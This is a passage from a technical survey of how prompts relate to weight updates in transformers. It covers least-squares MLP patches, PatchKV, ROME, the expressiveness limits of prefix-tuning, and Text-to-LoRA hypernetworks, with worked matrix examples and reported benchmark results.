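Chen and colleagues' proof that exact conversion is impossible concerns only the existing key and value weights of linear attention. For softmax attention, they say only that their own method is not exact, and they list an exact method as a topic for future research. Dherin and colleagues, who call their own theorem "a theoretical counterpoint" to this work, read the proof more broadly, as showing that exact conversion is impossible for standard architectures.

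Chen and colleagues' parameters also have to work for all queries, whereas a token patch has to work for only one. If the single-number attention layer could be changed for each query, it would not need an extra parameter either. Multiplying its output by 5 works for a query of 1, and multiplying by 1.44 works for a query of 3.

Chen and colleagues considered changing the feedforward network and expected that an exact conversion there "could still be a challenge". The difficulty is easy to state in terms of the token patch. One matrix $M$, added to the MLP's first matrix $W$, reproduces the pre-activations for all queries only if

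$$Mv = W\delta$$

for every pair of $v$ and $\delta$ that can occur. The shift $W\delta$ would have to be a linear function of $v$, and softmax attention gives no reason to expect this.

### The least-squares patch

If no matrix satisfies all these equations, one can look for the matrix that comes closest on a sample of queries. Dherin and colleagues proposed this, and Mazzawi and colleagues developed it into a method for language models. For queries with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and context vectors $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, they minimise

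$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |Mv_i - W\delta_i|^2.$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $M$ is zero, which means that $\sum_i (Mv_i - W\delta_i)\,v_i^T = 0$. Moving the terms with $M$ to one side gives

$$M = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W\delta_i\, v_i^T\Big)Z^{-1},\qquad Z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i v_i^T.$$

The solution is unique if $Z$ has an inverse, which requires the $v_i$ to span the whole space. With vectors of 4,096 entries, that takes at least 4,096 query tokens. With fewer tokens, many matrices fit equally well. Ridge regression is a common remedy. It adds a penalty $\rho\,\|M\|_F^2$ for large patches, which replaces $Z$ with $Z + \rho I$. For a single query token, the solution is then $W\delta\,v^T/(|v|^2 + \rho)$, which approaches the token patch as $\rho$ goes to zero.

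The earlier two-dimensional example shows what the method can and cannot do. There $W$ has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, and the context shifts every query by $\delta = (1, 0)$, so that $W\delta = (1, 0)$. For the queries $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$,

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\0 & 2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}Z^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends both queries to $(1, 0)$, so the fit is exact. It is also the sum of the two token patches, as it is whenever the query vectors are orthogonal. Averaging the two patches would give half the required shift.

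Now add a third query, $(0, 1)$, with the same shift. The matrix above sends it to zero, and refitting to all three queries gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & \tfrac13\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first entries of its outputs for the three queries are 4/3, 2/3 and 1/3, where each should be 1. The total squared error falls from 1 to 2/3, but the outputs for the two queries that the first patch got exactly right are now wrong too. No other matrix could be exact on all three queries. Since $(1, 1) = (1, -1) + 2\,(0, 1)$, a matrix that gives a first entry of 1 for both vectors on the right must give 3 for the one on the left.

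A constant bias fits all three queries and any others, because adding $(1, 0)$ to the MLP's first bias turns $Wv$ into $Wv + W\delta$ for every $v$. Other contexts need a matrix. If a context doubles the first entry of every query vector, the shift is $(1, 0)$ for $(1, 1)$ but $(3, 0)$ for $(3, 1)$. No constant bias reproduces both shifts, but the matrix fitted to the first two queries is exact.

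Dherin and colleagues tested the least-squares patch on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They fitted patches to between 1 and 100 queries about the same context and measured the error on 100 new queries. Patches fitted to only a few queries did well on those queries but worse on new ones. As the number of fitted queries grew, this gap narrowed and the patched outputs approached those of the model with the full context. The test was easy in one respect, because the fitted and new queries were all inputs to the same regression problem.

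### What the rank of a static patch measures

The formula for $M$ adds up one outer product per query, so its rank can grow with the number of queries. In the example it stays at one only because the context shifts every query in the same direction. Suppose that the context shifts $(1, 1)$ by $(1, 0)$ as before but shifts $(1, -1)$ by $(0, 1)$. The required changes $W\delta$ are then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the patch that produces both is

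$$M = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so this matrix has rank two. In general, the rank of the least-squares patch can't exceed the number of linearly independent shifts $W\delta_i$ or the number of linearly independent query vectors, so the patch can have high rank only if the context's effects are varied.

The fact that a token patch has rank one is no evidence that a rank-one LoRA adapter, which has to work for all inputs, could replace the prompt. The rank of a LoRA adapter is a limit that its developer chose.

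When Mazzawi and colleagues stored prompts with 16 or more facts, they had to simplify the fitted matrices by keeping only their 40 principal components, the directions that account for most of each matrix. That rank is far above one, but they don't say how accuracy varied with the number of components, so 40 may not be the smallest rank that works.

### Static patches on Gemma

Mazzawi and colleagues tested their method on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. For each example, they run the original model with the instruction and record every layer's attention outputs as targets. Then they run the patched model on the same text without the instruction. In each layer, they compute the remaining differences from the targets, fit a matrix by ridge regression and take the mean difference as a vector. They add both to the weights, scaled by a step size, and can repeat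 the procedure with further examples. Both runs include the correct answer, so they also fit the patch to the tokens the model should write.

The fitting requires no gradient descent and only ten examples for arithmetic, translation and detoxification, and five for capitals. The arithmetic prompts are instructions to add or multiply three single-digit numbers. The detoxification prompt is an instruction to rewrite an offensive sentence politely without changing its meaning. All scores below are for inputs that Mazzawi and colleagues did not use for fitting.

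| Task | Measure | Original model, with the prompt | Patched model, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | Correct answers | 100% | 100% |
| Detoxification | Toxicity of the output | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| French words into English | Similarity of meaning | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish words into English | Similarity of meaning | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Countries and capitals | Correct answers | 79.0% | 47.6% |

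These results show that one fixed update can make a model apply an instruction to new inputs. The arithmetic score is slightly inflated because Mazzawi and colleagues used the test examples to choose the best of ten fitting steps. In the detoxification test, the patched model removed as much toxicity as the prompted model but preserved the meaning less well, scoring 62 for similarity to the reference sentences, compared with 68 for the prompted model.

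For the last three tasks, Mazzawi and colleagues describe the patched model as highly comparable to the prompted one. That is reasonable for translation but not for capitals, where the patched model gives two fifths fewer correct answers than the prompted one. The original weights already store the capitals that the model names when prompted, so the lost answers come from the patch failing to reproduce the instruction's effect, not from missing facts. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It says the patched model does much better than the original model without the instruction, but doesn't report the original model's scores in that condition, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

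A harder test is to store facts that the model has never seen. Mazzawi and colleagues put invented dictionaries, which are lists of keys and values, into the prompt and asked for the value of a given key. With the dictionary in the prompt, the original model answered every question correctly, even for the largest dictionaries, which had 32 entries. They fitted the patches with three question templates, such as "the value of M["key"] is", and also tested them with three others, such as a request to retrieve an entry's content.

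| Entries in the dictionary | Patched model, same templates | Patched model, other templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The patched model does fairly well on familiar templates even with the largest dictionary, but it loses more than half of its correct answers when the wording changes. The paper doesn't report how the original model does on the new templates with the dictionary in its prompt, so some of the drop could come from harder questions, though a drop this large probably has another cause. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute it to overfitting and suggest tuning the ridge penalty.

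The formula suggests how such overfitting arises. A prompted model finds an entry by comparing the question with the keys in the dictionary, and it can do this for any wording. The patch has no dictionary, so it relies on a fixed mapping from the vectors that reached the MLP during fitting to the shifts they required. A new template produces different vectors, and the patch is correct for them only to the extent that they resemble the old ones in the relevant directions.

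### Patches for whole documents

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, apply the same least-squares method to documents of up to 170,000 tokens. They start with a model that keeps only part of the document's KV cache and fit a patch that compensates for the missing part. Their patch changes the last matrix of the MLP instead of the first. The vectors $h_i'$ that enter this matrix come from the run with the reduced cache, and the patch has to satisfy

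$$\Delta W\,h_i' = W(h_i - h_i') + (z_i - z_i')$$

as closely as possible. Here $W$ is the last matrix, $h_i$ is its input with the full cache, and $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the vectors on the residual path in the two runs. One matrix thus corrects both the MLP's output and the residual path, and the model needs no new bias.

Lee and colleagues don't know the future questions when they make the patch, so they fit it to reference texts derived from the document. In one kind, the model reads the document again after a request to repeat it. The other kind, which they call self-study, consists of the model's own answers to general instructions, such as collecting the key facts.

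On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, the patched model with no cache kept up to 73% of its full-cache accuracy, whereas the unpatched model's accuracy fell to almost zero. A static patch can therefore hold much of the content of a short passage, even when it is fitted without any of the questions.

Lee and colleagues also compared how well the patches fit the reference texts and the correct answers to new questions. They used perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability and equals one when it predicts every token with certainty. With 2% of the cache, the patch for the repetition task lowered the perplexity of its reference text from 6.18 to 1.00, as good as with the full cache. But it lowered the perplexity of the correct answers from 180.63 to 32.82, still more than three times the 8.79 obtained with the full cache. The self-study patch fit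 its reference texts less closely but did slightly better on the answers, with a perplexity of 28.34.

The method can fail completely on long documents. On retrieval tasks from a long-context benchmark, one of the two compression methods scored zero at every cache size tested, and adding the patch didn't help. Lee and colleagues switched to shortened versions of these tasks to compare the two.

### What this means for averaged steering vectors

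The bias in the worked example is a steering vector inside the MLP. It is exact in that example because the context shifts every query by the same amount. Averaging the context vectors, as Mazzawi and colleagues do, extends the method to cases where the shifts differ. The average works well if a prompt affects every token in much the same way, as a request for politeness might, but badly if the prompt requires a different response to each query. If the shifts for two queries are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, their mean is zero, so the steering vector has no effect even though the prompt strongly affects both queries. A dictionary is close to this case because each key needs a different value, and averaging the shifts for all keys removes what distinguishes them.

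This implies that steering vectors should imitate prompts about style or task better than prompts that contain many separate facts. The Gemma experiments don't test this prediction directly, because Mazzawi and colleagues always add the vector and the matrix together. Comparing the vector alone, the matrix alone, and both together would show which prompts need the matrix.

Mazzawi and colleagues conclude that averaging and low-rank updates are "native mechanisms of transformer instruction encoding". Their derivation doesn't support this, because the mean minimises the squared error for any collection of vectors, whatever process produced them. A small squared error in the activations also doesn't guarantee a small error in the model's output, since some directions affect the output more than others.

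### ROME as a member of the same family

ROME, the method for editing facts mentioned earlier, also makes a fixed rank-one change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it to test whether MLPs in the middle layers store facts. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, they change the second matrix of one MLP. They write $k$ for the vector that reaches this matrix at the last token of "Space Needle", and they need the matrix to return a new vector $t$. With $W$ now standing for that second matrix, the edit is

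$$\Delta W = \frac{(t - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1}k}.$$

This is the general rank-one patch, $W\delta\,w^T/(w^T v)$, with $k$ in place of $v$, the required change $t - Wk$ in place of $W\delta$, and $w = C^{-1}k$. The matrix $C$ describes which directions are common among the inputs to this MLP. Meng and colleagues estimate it as the average of $kk^T$ over Wikipedia text.

The choice of $w$ determines what happens to other inputs. The token patch uses $w = v$ and minimises the size of the change to the weights. ROME minimises the change to the outputs for typical inputs. Suppose that an edit has to send $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, and that $C$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, so that inputs tend to be large in their second entry. Then $C^{-1}k = (1, \tfrac14)$, and the two edits are

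$$\text{token patch: }\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{ROME: }\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both edits are exact for $(1, 1)$. For $(0, 1)$, the more common direction, ROME's edit changes the output by 0.2 instead of 0.5. It has a larger effect on $(1, 0)$, a less common direction.

ROME's edits work on reworded prompts more often than the dictionary patches did. Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), one at a time. In 96.4% of tests with rephrased prompts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one. It still preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of related subjects whose answers should not have changed, down from 78.1% before editing. These tests are easier to pass than Mazzawi and colleagues' test for exact answers, and each ROME edit stores only one fact,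 so the two methods aren't directly comparable.

Part of ROME's robustness probably comes from where and how it makes the edit. It acts at the last token of the subject's name, and a transformer computes the vector there from only that token and the ones before it, so text after "Space Needle" can't change it. To make the edit less sensitive to text before the name, Meng and colleagues average $k$ over 50 random beginnings. However, the edit works in only one direction. After an edit that teaches a model where the Space Needle is, the model needs a second edit to name the Space Needle when asked for the city's landmark.

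A token patch and ROME use the same formula but obtain the required change differently. A token patch takes it from what attention retrieves from a prompt. Without a prompt to draw on, ROME uses gradient descent on the activation to find a vector $t$ that makes the model predict "Paris".

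## Which weight updates a prompt can imitate

The translation from prompts to weight updates doesn't always work in reverse. Some fine-tuned models behave in ways that no prompt can produce in the original model, because a prompt can't change how an attention layer divides its attention among the tokens that follow the prompt.

Much of the research on this question uses prompts made of trained vectors instead of words. A soft prompt puts these vectors at the model's input, where word vectors would normally go. Prefix-tuning, which *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced, also trains the vectors at the prompt's positions in every later layer. A soft prompt can reproduce any word prompt, and a prefix can reproduce any soft prompt, so anything impossible with a prefix is also impossible with words.

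### What a prefix does to one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive the limit from the attention formula. Suppose that a query token gives the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to the content tokens, which are all the tokens after the prefix. Softmax turns these scores into weights $a_j$. A prefix of one token with score $s_0$ adds one term to the denominator:

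$$a_j' = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_r e^{s_r}} = (1-\alpha)\,a_j,\qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_r e^{s_r}}.$$

The prefix takes a share $\alpha$ of the attention and shrinks all the other weights by the same factor. If the query token attends to one content token three times as much as to another, it still does so with any prefix. With $o$ for the layer's original output and $u_0$ for the prefix's value vector, the new output is

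$$o' = \alpha\,u_0 + (1-\alpha)\,o.$$

The prefix moves the output towards a fixed point, $u_0$, and the content determines how far. Petrov and colleagues describe this less precisely as a bias in a constant direction. With a longer prefix, $\alpha$ is the prefix's total share of the attention, and $u_0$ becomes a weighted average of the prefix's value vectors. This average can vary with the query token, but it hardly varied in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined. The derivation assumes that the prefix does not change the content vectors, which is guaranteed only in the first layer.

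Two content tokens with scores $\ln 3$ and 0 have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their value vectors are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, the output is $(3, 1)$. Adding a prefix token with score $\ln 4$ takes half of the attention, which reduces the content weights to 0.375 and 0.125 but keeps their ratio at three to one. If the prefix's value vector is $(0, 6)$, the output becomes $(1.5, 3.5)$.

If fine-tuning reverses the sign of the matrix that produces query vectors, the scores become $-\ln 3$ and 0, the weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is $(1, 3)$. A prefix with the same score as before and the value vector $(-1, 5)$ also gives $(1, 3)$, so it can imitate this change for one text.

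A second text defeats it. Let this text have the same query token and the same scores, but with the two value vectors swapped. The original model returns $(1, 3)$ and the fine-tuned one $(3, 1)$, while the prefix gives $(0, 4)$. No other prefix matches both texts either. Since the query token and the content scores are the same in both, a prefix of any length adds the same vector $p$ and has the same share $\alpha$ each time. It would have to satisfy

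$$p + (1-\alpha)\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad p + (1-\alpha)\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $1-\alpha = -1$, which is impossible for a share between zero and one.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove a result of this kind for a whole block, including its MLP. For any one-layer transformer that meets certain conditions, they construct two examples that end in the same token and show that no soft prompt of any length can fit both, although changing the MLP's weights can. In experiments on three such datasets with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error, whereas fine-tuning the MLP or adding a rank-two LoRA adapter to it brought the error almost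 to zero.

They also compared the number of parameters each method needs. Some datasets of $n$ examples require at least $n$ prompt tokens, which is $nd$ parameters if each token is a vector of width $d$. A LoRA adapter needs at most a constant multiple of $nd$ parameters. These two bounds grow at the same rate, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA needs fewer parameters.

### New tasks and old skills

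Petrov and colleagues tested prefixes on small transformers. They first trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. After full fine-tuning, the model sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-token prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%. The original model attends to the smallest numbers first. Fine-tuning reversed this order, but the prefix could not. Fine-tuning also reduced the model's accuracy on ascending order to zero, whereas deleting a prefix restores the original model.

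Prefixes did much better when the model already had the necessary skill. Petrov and colleagues trained a four-head model to sort numbers in ascending or descending order, or to add one or two to each number. The input didn't indicate which of the four tasks to perform, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A one-token prefix raised this to between 90% and 98%, depending on the task. The researchers suggest that attention computes all four answers in parallel and that the prefix shifts the MLP's input so that the MLP selects one of them.

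A prefix can also combine skills. With a 12-token prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort a list and then add one to each number, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on double histogram, a task that replaces each number with how often it occurs in the list.

In a four-layer model, a rank-one LoRA adapter reached 92% on the double histogram task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%, so the number of parameters doesn't explain the prefix's failure. But the adapter changed the MLPs and not the attention matrices, so it could redirect attention only by changing the vectors that later layers receive, and a prefix changes those vectors too.

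Petrov and colleagues work out this indirect effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. The first layer's prefix adds new terms to the second layer's attention scores, but none of these terms compares the contents of the two tokens involved. For example, a prefix might make every token attend more to small numbers. To count copies, however, each number must attend to the numbers equal to itself, which requires comparing the two tokens. This may be why the prefix failed, although MLPs between the layers make the effect more complicated. A suitable prefix might also exist that training failed to find.

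In the first version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, which they softened to "potentially less expressive" in the published version. They leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. Their proof also doesn't cover a text prompt placed after the content, such as a question at the end of a document, because the prompt's tokens can then attend to the content.

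If prompts can only bring out skills that a model already has, then a prompt that makes a safety-trained model produce harmful output shows that the training hid the skill without removing it. Petrov and colleagues draw this conclusion, but it assumes that results from toy models also hold for large ones.

### Transformers that a prefix can steer to any function

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), proves that with suitable pretrained weights, a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any smooth function on a hypersphere (the set of all vectors of a given length) as closely as desired. This seems to contradict their earlier result.

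The prefix can approximate the function by acting as a lookup table. Each prefix token's key marks a point, and its value stores the function's output there. Suppose the inputs are directions on a circle, the prefix stores 10 for east and 20 for north, and each score is five times the dot product of the input and the stored direction. An input pointing east gives scores of 5 and 0, so the attention weights are in the ratio 148 to 1 and the output is 10.07. An input pointing north-east gives two equal scores, so the output is 15. Storing more points makes the approximation more precise, so the length of the prefix depends on the precision required.

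This is consistent with the limit on attention, because the relative weights on the content don't change. The prefix takes almost all of the attention, with $\alpha$ close to one, and the query token determines which stored values count most. In one layer, the result can therefore be almost any function of the query token but can hardly depend on the other content tokens. The two texts in the earlier example share a query token, so a lookup table would return the same answer for both. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* approximates functions of whole sequences with a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to sequence length.

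Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that one attention layer with random weights can approximate a very broad class of functions, given a suitable soft prompt for each. Their prompts make attention imitate kernel regression, a classical method that averages stored values, weighting each by how close its stored point is to the input. The prompt contains all the information about the function, in effect as a table of answers. Petrov and colleagues remark that anyone who already had such a table would not need a learning algorithm. As with token patches for untrained networks, a result that holds for random weights can't explain what a trained model has learned.

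Other universality proofs use a transformer designed for the purpose. Wang and colleagues divide the possible inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. They build a transformer in which the prompt specifies, by number, which function to compute. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompts by putting a specially designed non-linear function into the first layer. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, much as one computer can run any program.

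None of these proofs shows that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The first version of Petrov and colleagues' paper also gives an example where steering is impossible. In the simplified architecture they analyse, an MLP with a matrix of zeros destroys all information about the input, and no prefix can restore it. They think typical pretraining is unlikely to produce such a matrix.

Prompt length is a further obstacle. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that soft prompts are universal even for transformers with one layer and one head, but the number of prompt tokens needed to memorise any dataset grows exponentially with the size of the input and the precision required. *Prefix-Tuning+* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a long prefix leaves little attention for a short input, and vice versa. To avoid this, it replaces the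 prefix with a trainable module outside the attention head, which makes the method more like a weight update.

### Word prompts and soft prompts

With a vocabulary of $V$ words, there are only $V$ one-word prompts, but there are $V^V$ ways to assign a one-word answer to each one-word question. For three words, that is 3 prompts and 27 assignments. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one soft token can select any assignment, because the token's entries list the answers. In LLaMA-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they got 24,426 different continuations by using each token as a prompt. Varying a single soft token gave at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

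*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate items a transformer can memorise from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, and concludes that soft prompts gain at most a linear factor over words. It also proves an upper bound on the new information that a prompt of any length can supply to a given transformer. This bound need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' universality theorem, which allows for a larger transformer whenever the required precision increases.

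### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, ask when a prompt can make a pretrained model as good as possible at a new task. They start from the idea that a model trained on many tasks learns to infer from its context which task it is doing. An ideal model of this kind starts with a probability for each task and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. A prompt gives the model additional evidence about which task it is doing.

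They tested this by training small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips, each from a coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. To prepare the model for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a user could prompt it with 1,000 flips, 200 of them heads. The prediction is then 201/1002, or about 20%, and later flips hardly change it. In general, a long enough prompt can prepare the model for any single task to which pretraining gave some probability.

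Short word prompts are less precise. Six flips with one head give a 25% predicted chance of heads (2/8), and six flips without heads give 12.5%. Genewein and colleagues tried every sequence of six flips, and none was optimal. A soft prompt of six vectors was optimal for both a transformer and a recurrent network, because it put the network into an internal state that no sequence of six flips could produce.

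*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) shows that the best word prompt depends on the pretraining data, so a sequence with 70% heads is not always the best way to make a model produce 70% heads. By the formula above, a prompt of eight flips needs six heads, or 75%, to give a prediction of exactly 70%.

Prompting can fail to adapt a model to a mixture of tasks. Genewein and colleagues' second target was a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. After five heads in a row, the ideal prediction is 80%, while the unprompted formula gives 6/7, or 86%. More flips in the prompt can only concentrate the model's posterior over the coin's bias around one value, so they can't restrict it to 20% and 80%. None of the prompts that Genewein and colleagues tuned reached the optimum, and extending the soft prompts from 6 vectors to 25 didn't help. Full fine-tuning and a rank-four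 LoRA adapter on the transformer's attention matrices both reached it.

The Bayesian argument covers only prompts made of real tokens, so the failure of soft prompts here is an experimental finding. Soft prompts also brought an untrained transformer close to the optimum on this mixture, though its predictions soon got worse beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. The theory doesn't explain that success, which depends on how vectors unlike any token affect the network's activations. Genewein and colleagues point out that for large language models it is hard even to say which tasks are new, because nobody knows exactly which tasks the pretraining data contain.

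### The asymmetry

In softmax models, a single fixed weight update can only approximate a prompt's effect across all queries, so we have to use a small number of inputs to compare how well each can imitate the other. For any prompt and any one query token, some weight update gives the same output without the prompt if the non-zero conditions hold. In a block like Llama's, a single update to the MLP can do this for two query tokens at once if the vectors that enter each changed matrix are linearly independent. But for some transformers and weight updates, no prompt of any length, whether made of words or trained vectors, gives the same outputs as the updated model on two particular inputs.

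## Networks that write an adapter from a task description

Fitting a static patch requires new computation for every prompt. A hypernetwork does most of the computation in advance, by training on many tasks, and then turns a description of a new task into a LoRA adapter in a single forward pass. The adapter depends on the training tasks as well as the description, so it may improve a model's answers without reproducing the effect that the description would have had in the prompt.

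*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) trained one network to generate adapters for another. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) used LoRA adapters for known task types to guide a generator that reads instructions. In *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI applied the idea to current instruction-tuned models and tested it against several controls.

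### From a description to an adapter

One task description, for a set of school maths problems, begins "You will be tasked with interpreting mathematical situations described in words." An existing text encoder converts the description into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a trained layer reduces this to a vector $t$ of 64 numbers.

The adapter needs different factors at each place in the model. The hypernetwork therefore also learns a 32-number code $e_l$ for each layer and another, $e_m$, for each module, meaning each kind of matrix that it adapts. The main base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, has 32 layers, and Charakorn and colleagues adapt two modules in each, the matrices that produce the query and value vectors. The hypernetwork $H$ joins the three codes into one vector of 128 numbers and computes the two LoRA factors for that place:

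$$(A_{m,l},\ B_{m,l}) = H\big([\,t;\ e_m;\ e_l\,]\big).$$

The network generates the complete adapter in one forward pass from a batch of 64 such vectors, one for each combination of layer and module. At rank 8, the adapter contains 3.4 million numbers. The base model then answers questions using the adapter instead of the description. The researchers estimate that answering the first question this way takes less than a quarter of the computation needed with three worked examples in the prompt.

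The base model never receives the description. The description affects the adapter only through the 64 numbers in $t$, and everything else in the adapter comes from the hypernetwork's weights, which number 55 million in the largest version and 5 million in the smallest. The choice of encoder made little difference to the average benchmark score, which went from 65.9% to 65.6% when the embedding came from Mistral instead.

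### Copying adapters or minimising the task loss

Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork in two ways. In reconstruction training, they first fine-tune a separate adapter for each task, and the hypernetwork learns to output the same numbers. Its loss is the average absolute difference between the entries of the two adapters. In the other method, the hypernetwork never sees a finished adapter. The researchers add its output to the frozen base model, run the model on a question $x$ from the task, and minimise

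$$-\log p_{\,W_0 + \Delta W(t)}(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $\Delta W(t)$ is the generated update. The gradient passes through the frozen model and changes only the hypernetwork.

Neither method is context distillation, because the hypernetwork is trained to copy fine-tuned weights or to make correct answers more probable, not to match a model that has the description in its prompt. Other generators are trained with context distillation. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), for example, uses it to train a network that adapts a model to individual users.

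Reconstruction works well for tasks the hypernetwork has seen. With nine benchmark-specific adapters to copy, the generated adapters averaged 73.0% to 73.5% accuracy, depending on the hypernetwork's size, compared with 73.3% for the originals. With hundreds, accuracy fell to around 65% of the originals' accuracy.

Hypernetworks trained by reconstruction generalised poorly to unseen tasks. After about ten hours of training for each method, their adapters averaged 61.8% on ten new benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for adapters from hypernetworks trained on the task loss. Averaging the training tasks' adapters entry by entry gives a single adapter that scores 60.9%, so the hypernetworks learned little about writing new adapters from reconstructing hundreds of existing ones.

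Charakorn and colleagues attribute this to where fine-tuned adapters lie in weight space. If similar tasks had similar adapters, a network could place the adapter for a new task near those for similar tasks. They compared the adapters for three benchmarks with those for 479 other tasks and found no correlation between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how similar their adapters' factors were (between −0.01 and 0.01). Yet adapters for tasks with descriptions similar to a benchmark's tended to perform better on that benchmark (correlations of 0.14 to 0.27), even though their factors were no more similar to those of the benchmark's own adapter.

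Part of the reason is that different factors can produce the same update. Changing the sign of both factors leaves their product unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-3 & -4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two adapters have exactly the same effect, but the cosine similarity between their factors is −1, and averaging those factors gives an adapter that does nothing. When the researchers compared the products $BA$ instead of the factors, the correlations with task similarity rose to between 0.17 and 0.38.

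This can't be the whole explanation, because training the hypernetwork to reconstruct the products did not make it generalise better. The products may still differ too much between similar tasks, since fine-tuning can reach the same behaviour through different updates. The amount of data may also matter, because reconstruction gives the hypernetwork one target per task, 479 in total, whereas the task loss uses every question in every training set.

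### Scores on unseen tasks

For the main test, Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on the task loss, using 479 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, and 128 generated descriptions of each. They then tested it with new descriptions on ten benchmarks of reasoning, science, maths and programming. The table shows average scores for the largest version.

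| Condition | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 55.8 | 73.2 | 60.7 |
| Description in the prompt | 60.6 | 75.9 | 63.6 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 61.0 | 74.4 | 63.6 |
| One adapter trained on all tasks | 66.3 | 76.5 | 65.2 |
| Adapter generated from the description | 67.7 | 76.9 | 66.4 |

(Gemma also had the three examples in its prompt in the description condition and both adapter conditions.)

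The generated adapter scores 7.1 points higher than putting the description in the prompt on Mistral, but only 1.0 point higher on Llama. Comparing it with the multi-task adapter in the fourth row better shows what the description contributes, because that adapter comes from the same training tasks but doesn't change with the new task. On Mistral, the multi-task adapter gains 10.5 points over the question alone, and the generated adapter gains 11.9. The 1.4-point difference could come from the description, or from the hypernetwork's much larger number of trained weights. The smallest hypernetwork, whose 5 million weights are closest to the multi-task adapter's 3.4 million, scored 65.9%, slightly below that adapter.

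The advantage also varies between benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the generated adapter scored 75.5% and the multi-task adapter 68.0%. On the maths problems of GSM8K, the multi-task adapter scored higher, at 47.5% against 45.8%. Training the largest hypernetwork on 479 tasks instead of 64, with a proportionally larger training budget, raised its average from 66.0% to 67.7%.

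The prompting scores are probably somewhat low. On GSM8K, each of the three models scores exactly the same with the question alone, with the description and with the examples, which is hard to explain if the prompts really differed. The descriptions are also weak prompts. Charakorn and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write them and told it to focus on the general skills required and leave out the answer format, which a user would normally include. Giving the same description to the prompted model and to the network that writes the adapter makes the comparison fair, but a better prompt might close some of the gap.

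Some of the adapters' gains may come from answering in the required format. Given only the question, Mistral scored 45.0% on WinoGrande, below the 50% expected from guessing between its two options. Many of the training tasks are multiple-choice, so training on them could improve scores on any similar benchmark, whatever the task description.

### Mismatched and random descriptions

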